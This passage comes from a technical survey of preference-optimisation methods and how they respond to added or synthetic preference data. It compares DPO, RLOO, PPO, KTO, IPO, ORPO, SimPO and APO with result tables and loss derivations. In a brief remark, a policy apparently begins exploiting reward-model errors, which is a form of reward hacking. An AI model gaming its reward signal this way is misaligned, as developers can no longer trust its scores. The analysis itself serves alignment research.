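| 50,000 pairs, English | 43.3 | 2.7 | 46.4 | 7.5 |
| 50,000 pairs, 5 languages | 43.8 | 4.7 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| 50,000 pairs, 23 languages | 47.0 | 9.9 | 54.0 | 16.0 |
| 230,000 pairs, 23 languages | 50.2 | 11.2 | 53.4 | 16.4 |

RLOO reached its best result after four languages were added, for a total of five, while DPO improved most when the data covered all 23. On the 18 languages outside the five-language set, RLOO trained on that set won 54.9% of comparisons and lost 35.5%, whereas DPO won 43.3% and lost 39.5%. RLOO's gains evidently carried over to languages missing from its training data, while DPO's hardly did.

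When the 23-language set grew from 50,000 to 230,000 pairs, DPO's win rate minus its loss rate rose by 1.3 points and RLOO's by 0.4. This difference is too small to show that extra pairs suit DPO better. The difference in win rate alone was larger, with DPO gaining 3.2 points and RLOO losing 0.6, but DPO's loss rate also rose.

Dang and colleagues report that RLOO got much worse after half a pass through the larger set, possibly because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. By then it had trained on about 115,000 prompts, not many more than the 100,000 it processed in two passes through a smaller set. The limit may therefore have been how long the policy could train against this reward model rather than the number of distinct prompts. The million-prompt PPO runs at ByteDance reached a similar limit.

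In English, DPO did better than RLOO with two of the four training sets. After training on English alone, DPO won 52.0% of comparisons and RLOO won 47.5%. When the 50,000 pairs were spread over 23 languages, with about 2,200 in English, DPO's English win rate fell to 44.5% and RLOO's rose to 53.0%. With the larger set, which had 10,000 English pairs, DPO's rate rose to 57.5% while RLOO's stayed at 53.0%. Each figure comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but the pattern suggests that DPO needs enough pairs in each language it is supposed to improve.

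Dang and colleagues used the same reward model for both algorithms. DPO trained only on the model's rankings of stored pairs, while RLOO could use the model to score any new response. Because the reward model had been trained on other data, its scores carried information that the pairs did not contain. RLOO also compared two responses from the policy itself. In DPO's pairs, a translated answer nearly always lost to one written directly in the language, so the policy may have learned to recognise translations and little else, much as the policies in the safety experiments learned GPT-4o's style.

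### New responses from the SFT model

A simple way to bring DPO's data closer to the policy is to discard the stored responses and sample new ones from the SFT model. Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, did this with Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. They labelled the new pairs with a reward model trained on the original pairs. They also used this reward model to score the finished policies, which favours every method that used it in training.

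| Method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.938 | 1.108 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 1.499 | 2.911 |
| DPO on pairs sampled from the SFT model | 1.859 | 2.816 |
| PPO | 2.513 | 3.460 |
| DPO, then PPO | 2.801 | 3.784 |

New responses improved results on HH-RLHF but slightly worsened them on TL;DR, despite the advantage in scoring. This may be because relabelling removed more label noise from HH-RLHF, where the reward model agreed with 73% of held-out labels, compared with 78% on TL;DR. On both datasets, PPO stayed well ahead of DPO on sampled pairs.

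Gou and Nguyen also split roughly 80,000 pairs of sampled responses by the difference in reward within each pair. DPO scored 1.907 when trained on the 20,000 pairs with the largest differences, slightly more than on the whole set, while PPO did best with all the prompts. In hard pairs, where the difference is small, the two responses are nearly equal in quality, so the label for which is better is often wrong. DPO trains on that label, but PPO uses only the prompt and generates new responses.

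Gou and Nguyen's method, in the last row of the table, therefore trains with DPO on the easy pairs, then with PPO on the prompts from the hard pairs, using the DPO model as the new reference. In GPT-4 evaluations on HH-RLHF, the resulting model won 38.6% of comparisons with plain PPO and lost 22.4%. When they kept the SFT model as the reference in the second stage, the reward dropped from 2.80 to 1.92, below that of plain PPO.

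### Does online data close the gap?

If fresh responses explain PPO's lead, DPO should catch up when it trains on them too. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this with IPO, a close relative of DPO, so that only the source of the responses would differ.

An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human annotators, labelling every pair in four public datasets and later evaluating the trained policies. Offline IPO trained directly on these pairs. Online IPO used a smaller preference model, trained on the same pairs, to label responses that the policy generated during training. Both versions therefore relied on the same original preference labels.

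Tang and colleagues found that online training generally produced a better policy than offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning cannot explain this difference, because they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

To test whether online training won only because its responses were more varied, they saved all the pairs from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, the advantage largely disappeared, except on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm. The same pairs could thus be useful or nearly useless, depending on whether the policy was trained on them at roughly the stage when it would have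 generated them.

Offline training improved the SFT model only slightly even when both responses in every pair came from the final online policy, which was much better than the SFT model. It worked best on pairs in which at least one response came from the SFT model or resembled its output. The original pairs met this condition, since the SFT model had learned from both of their responses, but offline training on them still fell short of online training. The data therefore need to change as the policy does, so sampling a dataset once from the SFT model, as Gou and Nguyen did, is unlikely to close the gap completely.

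The offline policies were trained to rank the stored pairs, and they ranked 60 to 70% of them correctly, compared with fewer than half for the online policies. The online policies still wrote better responses, so rising accuracy on preference pairs during DPO is weak evidence that the policy's answers are improving.

When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair, online training was still ahead on most datasets, but the shuffled pairs now worked about as well as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of the rejected response. The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. All these models were from the T5 family and weak by current standards, so the size of the gap may differ in newer ones.

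### Conditions for a shared optimum

These results seem to conflict with the derivation of DPO, which starts from the same objective as RLHF. The two methods lead to the same policy only under certain conditions:

- They use the same reference model and the same β.
- The policy and the reward model can represent the same preferences.
- The pairs determine the relative reward of every response that the policy might give.
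- Both methods train all the way to their optimum.

Real training rarely meets any of these conditions. For example, Dang and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for RLOO, and Xu and colleagues' best PPO runs used a reference model that changed during training. Tang and colleagues found that preference models classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size, although the preference models had the advantage of seeing both responses at once. Developers also usually stop training early, which is sensible because the policy that scores highest under an imperfect reward model may be a bad one.

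Most theoretical work concerns the third condition. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be produced by RLHF. Suppose a reference model is asked why the sky is blue. It gives a plain answer half the time and a technical answer the other half, and never writes a poem. The data contain a single pair, in which the plain answer is preferred to the technical one. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the technical answer has a probability of zero and the plain answer does not. A policy that writes a poem 90% of the time and gives the plain answer otherwise therefore minimises the loss. RLHF would rule this policy out, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives.

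Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that this example needs an infinitely strong preference for the plain answer. They construct one in which the preferences are moderate and DPO learns the rewards almost correctly. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, and suppose that DPO's implied reward is too low by the same small amount δ for both answers in the data. Then

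$$\pi(y) = \pi^*(y)\,e^{-\delta/\beta}$$

for each of them, and the remaining probability goes to the poem. If β is 0.1 and δ is only 0.1, the two known answers keep 37% of the probability and the poem gets 63%. The loss cannot detect the error, since it depends on the difference between the two rewards, and δ cancels.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the failure is a matter of degree. Song, Swamy and colleagues measure it by coverage, which is the smallest number $C$ for which

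$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

holds for all prompts and responses. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. For DPO, $C$ must cover every possible policy, including one that always gives the response the reference model finds least likely. If that response has 100 tokens with a probability of one in a thousand each, $C$ is at least $10^{300}$, and the guarantee is worthless.

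For RLHF, $C$ only has to cover policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. The limit follows from the objective. The reference model pays no penalty, so the optimal policy can accept a penalty only as large as the reward it gains. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$, and hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

This limit is weak in practice. With rewards between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 100, and $C$ can grow exponentially with the divergence. The theorem shows that RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it doesn't predict how much the two methods' results will differ on a particular dataset. DPO's drift away from the data isn't always harmful, either. Song, Swamy and colleagues describe a case in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data and correctly shifts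 it to a better response that the data doesn't contain.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on responses that the policy generates during training. These responses need no labels or reward model. On TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged HyPO's summaries better than the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 rather than 69. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO, but only to 8.09 after HyPO.

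Part of the benefit of online training therefore requires no new judgements, but the rest seems to require them, since HyPO's win rates on TL;DR were still below those published for PPO. With the added penalty, a DPO-style method could also use unlabelled prompts, which might help keep the policy close to the reference model on topics that the preference pairs do not cover. Song, Swamy and colleagues sampled responses only to prompts already in the preference data, so their experiments did not test this.

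## How do KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and APO respond to added data?

The effect of added data depends mostly on how the loss treats an added chosen response. ORPO always trains the model to imitate it. KTO makes it more likely if it is labeled "good". DPO, IPO and SimPO control only the gap in likelihood between the chosen and the rejected response, and APO lets the developer choose whether each one's probability should rise or fall. In the experiment that comes closest to testing several datasets with each of several losses, the dataset that worked best with one loss seriously damaged performance with another.

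All five methods train on stored responses, as DPO does. Let $\rho(y)$ be the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_c) - \beta\rho(y_r)\big)$.

### KTO: single responses

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. It needs no pairs. Each record consists of a prompt, one response and a label:

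$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} -\lambda_g\,\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y) - z\big) & \text{if the response is good} \\ -\lambda_b\,\sigma\big(z - \beta\rho(y)\big) & \text{if it is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The baseline $z$ is β times the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss decreases as the rewards of good responses rise above this baseline and those of bad responses fall below it.

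KTO can therefore use responses that pair-based pipelines discard. The Tülu 3 rule kept only two of the four rated answers about the salty sea. If a mean rating of 4 or more counts as good, KTO could train on all four, two as good and two as bad. The added data can also be unbalanced between good and bad responses. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and adds 30,000 bad answers from a log of user complaints. The data then contain four bad responses for every good one, but the loss has a separate weight for each class, as *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) points out. Setting $\lambda_g$ to 4 and $\lambda_b$ to 1 restores the balance.

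The drawback is that "good" is an absolute label. If a developer splits a pair of poor answers into two KTO records, the better one is labeled good, and KTO makes the model more likely to produce it.

### IPO: a fixed margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses ordinary pairs but replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

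With τ = 0.1, the target gap between the two log-ratios is 5, and training penalises a gap above the target as much as one equally far below it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when one response always wins.

Synthetic labels often have this property, because a judge that runs without randomness gives the same verdict every time. Suppose a pair occurs many times in the data and a share $p$ of its labels favour response A. Minimising each loss for this pair gives the gap

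$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;\text{ for DPO,} \qquad \frac{2p-1}{2\tau} \;\text{ for IPO.}$$

If 90% of the labels agree and both β and τ are 0.1, the gap is 22 for DPO and 4 for IPO. If all the labels agree, DPO's gap is infinite and IPO's is 5. So repeating a pair or adding near-copies of it should do less harm under IPO. But IPO's target gap is the same whether the chosen response is slightly or much better. If the rejected response is gibberish and the policy reaches a gap of 15, the loss pushes the gap back towards 5.

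### ORPO: imitation plus a preference

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in one stage, without a reference model. Let $p(y)$ be the policy's average probability per token, computed as a geometric mean, and let the odds be $o(y) = p(y)/(1-p(y))$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_c) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{o(y_c)}{o(y_r)}\right).$$

The first term is SFT on the chosen response. It stays active after the policy has learned to order the pair correctly, so the policy can still learn from an excellent answer paired with gibberish, whereas DPO soon stops learning from such a pair.

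But ORPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen answer in every added pair. If a developer ranks four answers and forms all six pairs, the best answer is chosen three times, the second-best twice and the third-best once, so one in six of the examples to imitate is an answer ranked below two others. ORPO also seems poorly suited to the weak pairs of Geng and colleagues, which improved models under DPO but harmed them under SFT.

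### SimPO: no reference, no length

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and requires a lead of γ:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by it matters for synthetic data because the chosen responses are often longer. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that without this division, the model wrote long, repetitive text. For one version of Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

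SimPO has no reference model, so a pair's starting weight depends on how likely its responses are under the policy. Suppose that β = 2.5, γ = 1.4, and the policy assigns an average log-probability per token of −0.5 to its own responses and −0.9 to another model's. A pair of the policy's own responses then starts with a weight of 0.80. If the other model wrote the chosen response, the weight is 0.92, and if it wrote the rejected one, 0.60. DPO would start all three pairs at 0.5. SimPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs whose chosen response is unlikely under the policy, and the weight stays high until that response is more likely per token than the rejected one. DPO's weight falls much earlier. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO ordered correctly by log-ratio, the chosen response was still less likely per token than the rejected one.

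### APO: a direction for each response

A preference label shows which response is better but not whether either is good enough to learn from. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. Making a chosen response worth 8 more likely could make this model worse. Their method, anchored preference optimisation (APO), has a variant for each case. With $r(y) = \beta\rho(y)$, these are

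$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(r(y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y_r)\big),$$

$$L_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(r(y_c)\big) - \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big).$$

APO-zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It suits data whose chosen responses are better than the policy's own. APO-down makes both less likely, the rejected one more so, and suits data whose chosen responses are worse than the policy's. At the start of APO-down training, the two terms of the loss cancel for the chosen response, so only the rejected response's probability falls. As it falls, the chosen response's probability begins to fall too.

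The developer therefore has to know whether the added responses are better or worse than the model's own. For the same data, APO-zero may suit a weak model and APO-down a strong one.

### Four datasets and five losses

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They built four sets of preference pairs from these prompts, using GPT-4 Turbo to judge, revise or write responses where they needed a stronger model.

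- **Judged off-policy pairs:** the existing UltraFeedback responses and labels. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses.
- **Judged on-policy pairs:** two samples from the Llama model, ranked by the judge.
- **CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions):** the Llama model's answer is the rejected response, and a minimal revision of it is the chosen one. In one example, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three and otherwise keeps the outline of the answer.
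- **Stronger preferred:** the Llama model's answer is rejected, and an independent answer from GPT-4 Turbo is chosen.

They trained on each set with DPO, APO-zero, APO-down, SFT on the chosen responses, and a version of KTO adapted to pairs. The main benchmark was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. They used its June and August 2024 versions, which contain different questions. The starting model scored 41.5 on the June version and 40.5 on the August one. Each cell shows the change in points on the two versions, averaged over 18 checkpoints of one training run.

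| Loss | Off-policy | On-policy | CLAIR | Stronger preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.7 / +2.9 | +0.6 / +2.7 | −1.7 / +2.8 | −6.9 / −4.4 |
| KTO, paired | −2.9 / +1.2 | −0.5 / +1.1 | +0.8 / +2.9 | −5.2 / +0.5 |
| SFT | −1.6 / +0.4 | −0.9 / +2.6 | −0.9 / +0.9 | +0.5 / +2.7 |
| APO-zero | −2.0 / +1.3 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 |
| APO-down | +0.6 / +3.5 | +1.6 / +3.1 | −5.2 / −3.6 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

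CLAIR gave the best results in the table with APO-zero, but it lowered the score on both versions of the benchmark with APO-down. It was no better than ordinary judged pairs with DPO, so a developer who tested CLAIR only with DPO would have seen little reason to pay for its revisions.

The quality of the chosen responses explains much of this. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions improve on the Llama model's answers, so raising their probability helps. Most chosen responses in the off-policy set come from weaker models, and APO-down did best on that set. On-policy chosen responses are only slightly better than the model's average, so the choice of loss should matter less, and the differences between losses were smaller. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero for these pairs because it had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the better average on both versions.

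During training, DPO behaved first like APO-zero and then like APO-down, lowering the probability of both responses. This effect, called likelihood displacement, makes the policy less likely to produce a revision that it should adopt.

The last column shows that good chosen responses are not enough. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both the CLAIR and the stronger-preferred pairs, and the probabilities moved in much the same way, but the results were very different. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a contrastive loss exploits any difference between the responses. Most differences in a CLAIR pair are improvements, whereas two independent answers also differ in style, length and structure. Plain imitation of the chosen response did best on the stronger-preferred pairs, since it doesn't use the rejected one. The same problem appeared in safety training, where pairing GPT-4o's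 answers with the policy's own left models easy to attack. ORPO was not tested, but its SFT term might make it less vulnerable to such pairs.

The paper's results call for caution. For SFT on off-policy pairs, the June average is higher than the best checkpoint's score, which is impossible, and the June figures for SFT are identical for on-policy pairs and CLAIR. The August results for the two APO variants on stronger-preferred pairs may have been swapped, because they differ from the June results by about 10 points in opposite directions. The paper also used the same learning rate and β for all the losses.

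The most cited result comes from the best single checkpoint, APO-zero trained on CLAIR, which gained 7.65 points on the June version and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. DPO's best checkpoint on CLAIR gained only 0.55 points. On the August version, the two gained 5.95 and 5.05 points, so APO-zero's advantage shrank from 7.10 points to 0.90. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, APO-down with on-policy pairs scored highest instead.

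Real datasets usually mix sources, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring each pair with a reward model to choose its APO variant, but they did not test this.

### Existing pairs and regenerated pairs

Meng and colleagues compared more losses on fewer kinds of data. In their Base setting, they ran SFT on a pretrained model and then trained it on the existing UltraFeedback pairs. In the Instruct setting, they started from a finished chat model, sampled five responses to each prompt from it, and paired the ones PairRM ranked best and worst. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard.

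| Loss | Mistral 7B, Base | Mistral 7B, Instruct | Llama 3 8B, Base | Llama 3 8B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
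| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

Of these five losses, SimPO ranks first and DPO second on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting. IPO is last for both Mistral models but third for both Llama models, where ORPO is last. The model family affected the ranking more than the switch to regenerated responses did.

The Arena-Hard results differ. From Base to Instruct, ORPO rose from fourth place to second for Mistral, while DPO fell from second to fourth. For Llama, SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 7.5 points to 1.2, which is within the margin of error.

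The starting model changed along with the data, so neither shift can be attributed to the new responses. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO improved the Llama Base model by 6.0 points but the Llama Instruct model by only 2.5. This difference fits ORPO's loss, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response, because a strong model may learn little from imitating the best of five of its own answers. However, ORPO improved Mistral slightly more in the Instruct setting than in the Base setting.

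### Better labels for every loss

A later experiment by Meng and colleagues is more informative about augmentation because the starting model stayed the same. They used ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, instead of PairRM to rank the responses generated for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then repeated the training.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | GSM8K, PairRM | GSM8K, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
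| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 54.5 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 58.2 | 56.3 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 50.7 | 55.7 |

AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 7.9 to 11.2 points with four of the losses, but by only 1.0 with KTO. On GSM8K, however, KTO improved most, by 9.4 points. The paper doesn't explain this pattern, but it does show that better labels help some losses more than others. Similarly, eva's synthetic prompts helped SimPO and ORPO more than DPO.

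Meng and colleagues conclude that better data and a strong starting model reduce the differences between algorithms. This holds for the top three methods on Arena-Hard, as DPO, IPO and SimPO finished within 1.4 points of one another. But on AlpacaEval 2, the gap between the best and worst of all five loss functions grew from 16.2 to 19.6 points.

The algorithms' ranking on mathematics is nearly the reverse of their ranking on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO came closest to preserving the model's GSM8K score from before this training, which was 68.7. To test whether imitation was responsible, Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO. Its GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4. So the term that makes ORPO copy every added response also seems to protect skills that the added data doesn't cover.

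### Rejected responses that the policy writes itself

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, tested one augmentation under both DPO and ORPO. Their method, SAPO, needs only prompts and good answers:

1. A program picks a random point in the good answer and marks the next 256 tokens as a segment.
2. A slowly updated copy of the policy, whose weights are a moving average over training, rewrites the segment.
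3. The rewritten segment goes back between the original beginning and end. The result is the rejected response, and the original answer is the chosen one.
4. The pair enters a buffer of 2,000 pairs, from which training draws at random. New pairs gradually replace the oldest.

The rewritten segment might, for instance, wrongly describe the molecule ATP as a backup supply in an answer about how cells use energy. No judge checks that the new segment is worse, so the labels are correct only if the original answer is better than the policy's. The original and rewritten parts may also fit together badly, and the policy could learn to recognise the join.

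Yin and colleagues used about 7,600 conversations from the Capybara dataset and compared SAPO with training on the dataset's own pairs. They averaged scores across six academic tests.

| Loss and model | Average, original pairs | Average, SAPO | IFEval, original pairs | IFEval, SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 3 8B | 63.3 | 65.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| DPO, Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 64.7 | 35.3 | 44.6 |
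| ORPO, Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 67.4 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| ORPO, Mistral 7B | 64.2 | 65.1 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Replacing the original rejected responses with self-written ones did not hurt performance under DPO or ORPO, and the gains were larger under DPO, particularly on IFEval. This may be because ORPO learns mainly by imitating the chosen responses, which SAPO leaves unchanged. But the DPO version of SAPO also updated the reference model during training. With a fixed reference, it scored 44.3 on IFEval for Llama, slightly less than DPO on the original pairs, and 41.1 for Mistral, still well above DPO's 35.3. DPO also started from an SFT model, whereas ORPO started from the pretrained model.

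With ORPO and Llama, Yin and colleagues also tried sampling directly from the current policy, without the averaged copy and the buffer. The IFEval score fell from 50.4 to 36.7. They think the policy changed so rapidly that the training data became unstable. Fresh samples may therefore need smoothing when no judge filters them. Rewriting whole answers instead of segments gave 52.0 on IFEval but slightly lower scores on the other tests.

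### How much data each loss needs

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained an SFT version of Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on varying numbers of UltraFeedback pairs. CPO adds an SFT term to a DPO-like loss and uses no reference model. All four methods reached their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and scored lower with the full set of 63,000. Saeidi and colleagues infer that SFT accounts for most of the performance and that a small preference set is enough afterwards.

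Another possible cause is too many training updates rather than too many distinct pairs. Each run made one pass through its data in batches of eight, so 1,000 pairs gave 125 updates and the full 63,000 gave about 7,900. Meng and colleagues used batches of 128 on about as much data as the full run, which gives roughly 500 updates. MT-Bench is also a coarse measure for this purpose, as Meng and colleagues found that it barely separates the methods.

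The losses differed more clearly when Saeidi and colleagues skipped SFT and trained the pretrained model directly. On MT-Bench, KTO and CPO matched the SFT model, while DPO and IPO fell short. CPO trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. KTO pushes good responses above a baseline that is never negative, so they have to become more likely. The DPO and IPO losses can fall without any good response becoming more likely. This suggests that KTO, CPO and ORPO are safer choices when the added data must also teach the model how to answer at all.

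### Do the differences survive tuning?

Saeidi and colleagues found that KTO beat DPO on most of their tests. They used the same hyperparameters for every loss, but this did not treat the losses equally, because β = 0.1 has a different effect in each formula. When Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately, DPO beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. They also found that many DPO variants had no advantage over the original.

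They also tuned the methods unequally. They tried four learning rates for every loss, but the number of other settings they tried varied: up to 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, three values of β for DPO and KTO, and four values of the one extra setting for IPO and ORPO. They left KTO's weights for good and bad responses at 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes part of the performance of SimPO and KTO to their additional settings. With γ fixed at 0, SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 6.4 to 1.7 points for the Mistral Base model and from 5.3 to 4.1 for the Instruct model. A team that adds data and keeps its old settings may not see the remaining advantage. According to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), such tuning is unavoidable across these methods and often takes a lot of computation.

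More recent comparisons vary either the loss or the data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B, by then an old model, with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mixture of general and safety data. DPO and KTO gave the most accurate answers on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and PPO and DPO were the safest. ORPO was the least safe, and its safety fell sharply on harmful prompts from new sources. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO inherits SFT's weaknesses, which would mean that imitating safe answers does not carry over well to new kinds of request.

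*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares many preference datasets under DPO alone. Its selected mixture, UltraMix, did better than larger individual datasets. The paper used only one algorithm on the grounds that each training method has its own data requirements, so a mixture chosen for DPO still needs testing before a team uses it with ORPO or KTO.

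## When does augmentation make the model worse?

Added preference data does the most harm when its labels are wrong in a consistent direction. Random errors mainly weaken the training signal, and some loss functions can partly correct for them, but a judge's bias adds up over thousands of pairs until the policy learns it. It is harder to notice when training makes the policy's answers less varied, or when test questions among the added prompts inflate its test scores.

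### From the judge's bias to the policy

Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer a short explanation of the blue sky to a long one. If 30% of the labels flip at random, the short answer still wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the comparisons. If a judge instead picks the longer answer in 30% of cases, whatever its content, the short one wins only 0.7 × 60% = 42%. Most labels then favor the long answer, and adding more labels from the same judge would reinforce the error.

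Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this bias in *One Goal, Many Challenges*. They took UltraFeedback pairs whose responses differed most in length, marked the longer response as chosen, and mixed these pairs with ordinary ones. They trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture with several losses. These included conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO), which are variants designed for random label errors, and CNRPO, the paper's own method. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 150 prompts with the SFT model's.

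| Loss | Win rate, 30% biased pairs | Mean length in tokens | Win rate, 50% biased pairs | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2 | 407 | 35.5 | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2 | 372 | 43.3 | 426 |
| cDPO | 33.5 | 366 | 29.4 | 361 |
| rDPO | 57.0 | 450 | 58.3 | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9 | 363 | 46.2 | 352 |

As the share of biased pairs rose, answers grew longer under DPO, IPO and rDPO. The rDPO model wrote the longest answers and won most often, so a developer who looked only at GPT-4's verdicts would have chosen the model with the strongest length bias. Its answers may also have been better in other ways. Length alone doesn't explain the win rates, since with 30% biased pairs, CNRPO won 49% of comparisons and cDPO won 34%, though their answers were nearly equal in length. A length-controlled win rate would help to separate the effect of length from that of other qualities, as it did in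 the RRM experiment.

CNRPO targets length bias during training. It first uses a small dataset rich in biased pairs to teach the model to write longer answers whenever a special trigger appears in the prompt. In the main training, a pair counts for less if the model already prefers the chosen response when given the trigger, because length may explain the label. The method needs examples of the bias, so it can't remove a bias that nobody has noticed.

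Judges also favour answers from their own model family. Song's survey credits this finding to Wataoka and colleagues, who recommend using a judge from a different family. It's less clear how much of this bias a trained policy inherits. Any inherited bias could easily go unnoticed, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval 2.

The size of a measured improvement can depend on the judge. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares its variant of DPO with the original on Qwen2.5-7B. With the judge used for the paper's main results, the variant won 61.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on the Vicuna set. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it still came out ahead, but by much less, winning 56.8% and 61.3%.

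The most direct check is to have people compare answers to prompts held out from training. Lee and colleagues did this when they compared AI and human labels, so their evaluation doesn't depend on the labelling model's preferences. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from a tie. People have biases too (Chatbot Arena voters seem to have preferred some toxic answers), so evaluators need instructions about what to reward.

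### What random errors do to DPO

Let $m$ be the scaled margin in favour of the response that is truly better, and suppose that a share ε of the labels is wrong. The expected DPO loss on such a pair is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m),$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = -\big(\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\big).$$

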